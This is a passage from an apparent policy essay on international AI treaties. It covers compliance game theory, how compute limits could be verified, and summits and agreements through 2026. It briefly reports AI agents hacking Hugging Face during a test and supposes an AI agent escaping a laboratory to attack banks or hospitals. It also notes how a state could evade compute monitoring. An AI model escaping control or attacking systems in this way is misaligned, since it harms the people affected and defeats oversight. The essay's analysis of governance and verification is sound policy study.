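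Nuclear inspection rules show the danger of exempting military uses. States without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from routine inspection to fuel military submarines, and critics have long worried that a government could use this as cover for making a bomb. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes a better approach. It has no general exemption for military bases, but the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers during a challenge inspection.

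Scher and colleagues follow the second approach. Sensitive sites could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, but the compute limit would still apply. Scholefield and colleagues would "ideally" include military models, which suggests they expect resistance.

The most promising compromise is to exempt how armed forces use AI but not how they train it. Military data centres could then have monitoring devices that report only total computation, though realists would insist on the same devices at the rival's bases.

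### When would a state comply?

The earlier example of repeated choices assumed that a state would notice cheating within a year, but detection could take longer. As before, each state gets 3 per period when both comply, a state gets 4 per period while its cheating is undetected, and each gets 2 per period once the treaty has collapsed. Let δ be the weight a state gives to the next period's payoff relative to the current one's, which was 0.9 in that example.

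Complying forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). If the rival needs k periods to discover the cheating, cheating is worth

[4(1 − δᵏ) + 2δᵏ]/(1 − δ)

The state does at least as well by complying if 3 ≥ 4 − 2δᵏ, which simplifies to

δᵏ ≥ 1/2

If the rival needs one period to detect a violation, δ must be at least 0.5. If it needs four, δ must be at least 0.84, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. Governments must therefore be more patient when detection is slower.

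A government with a yearly discount factor (δ) of 0.9 would comply even if its rival needed six years to catch it cheating. But a leader who expected to lose office soon might have a δ of 0.6, and would comply only if detection took about 16 months or less. That delay has to include the time the rival takes to respond after discovering the violation, as North Korea's nuclear programme showed.

As before, the condition fails if cheating brings a decisive strategic advantage before anyone finds out, because the cheating state then gets a payoff of 4 forever. Patience makes cheating more attractive in this case, since a patient state gives more weight to a permanent victory.

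In practice the cheat would be unsure of winning. If h is its chance in each period of gaining a permanent advantage, the condition becomes

[δ(1 − h)]ᵏ ≥ 1/2

If the yearly δ is 0.9, an h of 20% shortens the longest safe delay from more than six years to about two, and an h of 40% shortens it to little more than one year.

A belief that superintelligence is dangerous helps a treaty more than patience does. In the earlier example of two states, a state that saw more than a 25% chance of catastrophe did not want to race alone, whatever its rival could detect. Two governments that shared Miotti's view of the danger would mainly need reassurance about each other. If either thought it could control superintelligence, the threat of ending the treaty would not be enough to restrain it, and the other would have to stop its project before it succeeded. Scher and colleagues therefore propose gathering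 chips in known places, where other states could disable them, and authorising attacks.

### How well could anyone check?

Scholefield and colleagues rank four kinds of verification from the least to the most feasible: devices in the chips, inspections, remote sensing, and customs and financial records. Customs and financial records are not the most reliable, though. Customs officials already try to keep advanced chips out of China, and smugglers still get large numbers through.

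Large data centres are easier to find than smuggled chips. The table shows which clusters Scher and colleagues think governments could find, and how long each would need for a training run. The times extend their estimate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, assuming that larger clusters are equally efficient.

| H100s in a hidden cluster | Could governments find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
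|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No need to declare it | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 12 days |

A state could break the limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than two weeks with a cluster of 1,000 chips, which its rivals might not notice. But models trained with that much compute existed in 2024 and did not threaten anyone's survival. If the danger began at 10²⁶ or above, the same cluster would need at least three years to reach it, and a faster one would be easier to find. A low limit does not have to be perfectly enforceable, because its main benefit is the time between the first violation and a dangerous system.

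Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could prevent training by replacing the cables with slower ones. They could also repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. Devices inside the chips would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expected designs that could withstand a hostile government to take another two to five years to develop, and adding them to existing chips would take longer. Until then, somebody would have to watch the building, or the chips would have to stay off.

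These methods work best against large new training runs. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would do little to bring about superintelligence, so their draft lets people keep using them. That judgement no longer holds up well, because AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. A state could use permitted models on permitted chips to do forbidden research. To detect this, an inspector would have to know what the models were working on, which is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

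Better training methods would also shorten the times in the table. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After four years at that rate, the hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need about two weeks to reach a level that had once taken it three years. A treaty that limited only compute would therefore give less warning every year.

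This is why the MIRI draft restricts research, with stated reluctance. Checking compliance is the least certain part of the plan. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. A handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers could still escape notice.

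Critics of global governance expected AI treaties to lead to surveillance, and their concern is reasonable for treaties that monitor research. Chip monitoring affects a few hundred companies and their buildings, but to monitor research, governments would have to follow people from job to job. A scientist in Toronto might have to explain her work to a Chinese official.

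## What have governments agreed to, and which view does the record support?

No government has signed anything like the treaties that campaigners have drafted. But since 2023 governments have issued many declarations and promises about AI and set up a few institutions, so we can compare what realists and cosmopolitans expect with what has happened.

Realists expect governments to make statements that nobody enforces, the strongest states to deal directly with each other and build rival clubs, and any binding rules to leave out military work. Some cosmopolitans expect shared danger to create common institutions. If they are right, more states should join these institutions over time, and governments should move from stating principles to accepting duties and letting outsiders check that they fulfill them.

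The best evidence against the realists would be the United States or China accepting an outside check on its own frontier AI, and the best evidence against the cosmopolitan prediction would be a serious accident that everyone noticed but that changed no rules. Neither event would show whether every person counts equally, because that is a moral claim.

### Wide membership and weak rules

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The signatories agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that many of the risks called for international cooperation. Each country remained free to choose its own rules, and nobody was assigned to check what it did. The summit's most useful result was probably an international scientific report on AI safety,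 led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Later summits did not produce stronger rules. China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul in May 2024. The number of signatories doubled in Paris in February 2025, when about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration. But the United States, which had signed before and has most of the world's compute, refused, as did Britain. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and national security, and the American vice president, JD Vance, used his speech at the summit to warn against excessive regulation.

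The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which all 193 members can take part. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", the Dialogue cannot make rules, and neither covers military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay against.

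That vote fits neither view well. Cosmopolitans would not expect the leading AI power to oppose a scientific report, and realists would not expect a great power to bother opposing a panel that could not restrain it. American officials may have feared that the panel would influence later rules.

Only one of these agreements is a treaty that sets duties for how states use AI. Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence* describes the Council of Europe's convention, which all three signed in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to take effect. Governments must then protect human rights when they use AI, but they can choose how far those duties apply to private companies. They report to a conference of the parties, which cannot punish them. The convention also leaves out national defence, as realists would predict.

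### Did an accident lead to stronger rules?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running. On 21 September, the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). The same day, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI. The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

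By early December, the hack had produced more warnings and another declaration, but no binding international rules. This counts only a little against the cosmopolitan prediction, because a few months is a short time and the hack was much less frightening than a disaster with many deaths would be.

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence. He responded by asking every country to license AI companies, make their executives liable for serious harm, halt the most dangerous research and keep unsafe companies out of its market. A government can do all this without a global body, although a country with a small market would have little influence over an American company.

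### What the Security Council heard

France brought the heads of three AI companies before the UN Security Council on 23 September. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said badly managed AI could be a risk to all humanity. He asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for loss of control. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that people could "lose control of the future to AI". Both said no single company or country should hold all the power.

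The governments responded differently:

- Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies were right that they could not be left to prevent a disaster alone. He wanted a single set of global safety standards and promised to pursue it through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027.
- Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a new global structure. He offered to share the benefits of American technology with allies and partners.
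- China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country should be free to choose its own AI. He warned against cliques that force others to take sides and against "digital hegemony", and he promoted open-source models.

The American and Chinese positions are close to what a realist would predict. The United States has the strongest companies and wants other countries to use their products. China is behind and presents its open models as a way to avoid depending on the United States. Neither government asked the Council to restrain the laboratories in its own country.

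The Security Council only listened, but it could try to make a rule on AI for every state, as it did on terrorist financing in 2001. The United States and China could each veto such a rule.

The companies' behaviour is harder to explain because both theories are mainly about states. Neither offers much explanation for why the people leading a race would ask governments to control it. Amodei and Altman might fear the danger, want rules that also slow their competitors, or both. Whatever their motives, they did not persuade their own government, which has the most power to act on their advice.

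### Two very different clubs

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Iran, Vietnam, Togo and others signed two weeks later.

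By November the organisation had 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The United States is not a member.

The organisation will have a headquarters in Shanghai and decision-making procedures, but its founders do not intend it to limit AI. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency, describes three priorities: helping developing countries use AI, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. It adds that joining will not put unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development.

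Cosmopolitans can welcome this as a way to share the benefits of AI, but the organisation could also increase China's influence. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of mostly ex-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising technical standards among the organisation's main functions. If hospitals in 38 countries bought systems that followed standards from Shanghai, switching to an American supplier later could be expensive. Pax Silica, the American coalition for chips and minerals, is more openly a club because it chooses members for their political alignment.

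The United States has also used an existing group for its own purposes. It held the G20 presidency in 2026 and brought the group's innovation ministers to Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where they agreed on a joint statement on 2 September. U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists its six subjects:

- policies that favour innovation;
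- technology for opportunity and prosperity;
- training for technical workers;
- intellectual property and AI;
- technical standards;
- industrial investment and supply chains.

None of these is about catastrophic risk, although technical standards could include safety. Ministers also endorsed the "Carolina Principles", which call on countries to fund basic research, bring more of it to market and help people adopt technology they can trust. These commitments are voluntary. RYT9's *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี*, a Thai news report, says the ministers also warned against overly strict rules for new technologies such as AI.

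China used the meeting to argue for its own approach. Its delegate, deputy commerce minister Jiang Chenghua, called for open-source AI and a leading role for the UN in setting standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). The two rivals could sign the same text because both want growth and neither had to give anything up.

This statement is the best evidence that bringing the important states together doesn't always lead to stronger rules. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Russia and the EU, and its ministers reached consensus on the dangers of regulating too much. The host also has some control over who attends. In November 2025 Trump announced that South Africa, a member since the group began, would not get an invitation to the 2026 leaders' summit in Miami.

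### What Trump and Xi agreed

The most important talks have been between just the United States and China. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed. An earlier attempt, a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

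Xi and Trump met in Washington in September. Xi urged that AI stay under human control and Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

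Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. This matters because each government has reasons to keep quiet. If a Chinese AI agent escaped from a laboratory and started breaking into American banks, a quick warning could stop the US government from mistaking it for an attack. But it would also reveal what the laboratory had been building and that its security had failed.

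Governments solved part of this problem for nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union was slow to admit the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires a country to report the time, place and nature of any accident at its reactors that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. Reporting nuclear weapons accidents stayed voluntary. The AI channel has no comparable public definition, but the convention suggests that governments could write one within months if they wanted to.

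Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Benton, 2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hold back innovation.

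The next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had agreed, more specifically, that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In 2024 President Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new agreement seems to extend that one to other kinds of force.

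Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. An officer who approves 500 AI-selected targets in one minute is "involved", but he can hardly have checked them. The word "major" could also exclude a small drone strike that starts a larger war. Neither government could easily tell if the other had broken the agreement, since satellite images cannot show whether a person or a machine gave an order.

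Both countries probably gave up little by making this promise, because few commanders want a machine to start a war without their approval. But a shared norm could still be useful in a crisis. If an AI system recommended an immediate attack, an officer who wanted to wait could cite his own president's commitment.

The rivalry over chips continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with this competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. Realists would expect two rivals to cooperate to avoid an accidental war while each tries to weaken the other.

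### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants to turn these loose promises into something broader. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
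3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. People use AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

So far, no other government has adopted this British proposal. Britain's AI Security Institute planned to publish more detailed standards before the Miami summit in mid-December, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries.

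Almost any government could endorse the first and last guardrails without changing its behaviour, but the other two are harder to accept. If China agreed to independent checks, negotiators would have to decide whether a foreign expert could test a model inside a Chinese laboratory or whether a Chinese institute would do it alone. A compact that left this open would add little to the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China have already signed.

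The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block or weaken the compact. In September its ministers warned against strict rules, and Trump's position has not visibly changed since. Burnham's best chance may be to start with incident reporting, because the United States and China have already accepted the idea between themselves.

### How well did the predictions do?

| | Who joined | What binds them | Who enforces it |
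|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Nothing | Nobody |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | The US, Britain, the EU and several others, but not China | Human rights duties, once in force; defence excluded | Each state, which reports to the other parties |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Open to all 193 UN members | Nothing | Nobody |
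| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | 38 founding members, including China and Russia | The organisation's charter, with no limits on building AI | Nobody |
| G20 innovation statement (2026) | The G20's ministers | Nothing | Nobody |
| Declaration on human control (2026) | 22 countries | Nothing | Nobody |
| Trump–Xi promises (2026) | The US and China | Political promises | Each watches the other |
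| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Nobody yet | Undecided | Undecided |

The realists' predictions look much better at first sight. No international agreement limits what an American or Chinese laboratory may build. The two strongest states deal with each other directly, and each leads a group that the other has not joined. The cosmopolitans were right that membership would grow, from 28 countries at Bletchley to all 193 in the Global Dialogue, but the rules have not become stronger.

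However, much of this evidence fits both views. Successful agreements often begin with ones that set no limits. In 1985, governments signed a convention to protect the ozone layer that did not limit any chemicals, and they added strict limits two years later. The limits under the 1992 convention on climate change have been much weaker. After three years, the AI declarations could still lead to either result.

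The rough calculation below shows which observations matter most. It uses guesses about how likely each observation would be if one side's predictions were right.

| Observation | If realists are right | If cosmopolitans are right |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations that bind nobody | 95% | 80% |
| Separate American and Chinese clubs | 80% | 40% |
| No binding international rules within months of the Hugging Face hack | 90% | 60% |
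| A large change in American policy after an election | 20% | 40% |

The declarations hardly help to decide between the views, because we would expect them under either. The rival clubs are twice as likely if the realists are right as they are under the other view. Someone who began with no preference and treated the four observations as independent would end up about 64% confident in the realist predictions, which is moderate support and less than the table of agreements might suggest.

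The change in American policy between Biden and Trump counts against the realists. Under Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe convention, led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI and supported a Chinese one. Under Trump, it refused to sign the Paris summit statement and voted against the UN panel. America was far ahead in compute under both presidents. Structural realism explains what states do mainly by their position relative to other states, so it does not easily explain such a large change in policy when that position stayed much the same.

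Realists can reply that neither president let outsiders restrain American frontier AI and that both restricted chip sales to China. This is a good reply about binding limits, but it doesn't explain why one president joined harmless institutions and the next fought them. The election is a simpler explanation for that change.

The observations are also not fully independent. Trump's dislike of global rules may explain both the rival clubs and the weak response to the hack. Leaving out the response to the hack for that reason lowers confidence in the realist predictions to about 54%. A different American president could quite quickly make the record look more cosmopolitan, at least in formal agreements.

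Xi's repeated calls for human control do not help decide between the views either. They could reflect real concern, but a country that is behind in AI also benefits from rules that slow the country ahead. China's own organisation would be better evidence of concern if its members had agreed to let someone inspect their laboratories.

### Would a deal between two powers lead to a wider one?

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. Less than two months later they and Britain signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. More than 100 countries eventually joined, but France and China stayed out. In 2013 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to reduce HFCs, greenhouse gases whose use the Montreal Protocol had encouraged, and three years later governments added binding limits on them to the protocol. In both cases a deal between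 a few powers made a wider one easier.

But some agreements never gain new members. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, negotiated a series of treaties on long-range nuclear weapons. China, Britain and France never joined any of these treaties, and the last one expired in February 2026.

The difference seems to be whether the powerful states need other countries to cooperate. Banning their own nuclear tests would not stop other countries from testing, and cutting their own HFCs would not stop factories elsewhere from making more. But the two superpowers owned nearly all the long-range nuclear weapons, so they could limit most of the danger themselves.

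For now, AI is more like the second case. Suppose the danger from AI amounts to a loss of 100 for the United States. A deal with China would remove 80 of that loss and a global body would remove 95, but sharing control with the body's other members would add 20. If the United States had no other option, it would gain by joining the body, since 95 is much more than 20. Once it had a deal with China, though, joining would remove only another 15 and still add 20, so the United States would refuse to join, and the deal would become a substitute for the body.

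If frontier AI spread to more countries, a deal with China might remove only 50. A global body would then remove another 45, which outweighs its downside of 20. So the deal could be a substitute for a global body now but become a step toward one if frontier AI spreads. The wider agreement might well resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the two leading states keeping what everyone else has to give up, because they would have settled the main terms before the others joined.

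Other governments could make that less likely by getting involved early. Brookings lists widening the dialogue to other countries among the questions Washington and Beijing still have to settle. The incident channel is a good place to start, since an AI agent that escapes from an American laboratory could attack a hospital in Nairobi. If the two governments published a definition of an incident and agreed to warn any country in danger, others could join the arrangement without seeing either military's secrets.

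The Trump–Xi promises are currently too vague to be much of a step toward wider agreement or a substitute for it. The two leaders are due to meet again at the Miami summit, where Britain wants governments to discuss its proposed standards. They could support common rules for reporting incidents without accepting any limit on what their laboratories build. If they reject even those rules and keep other governments out of their talks, the talks will look much more like a substitute.
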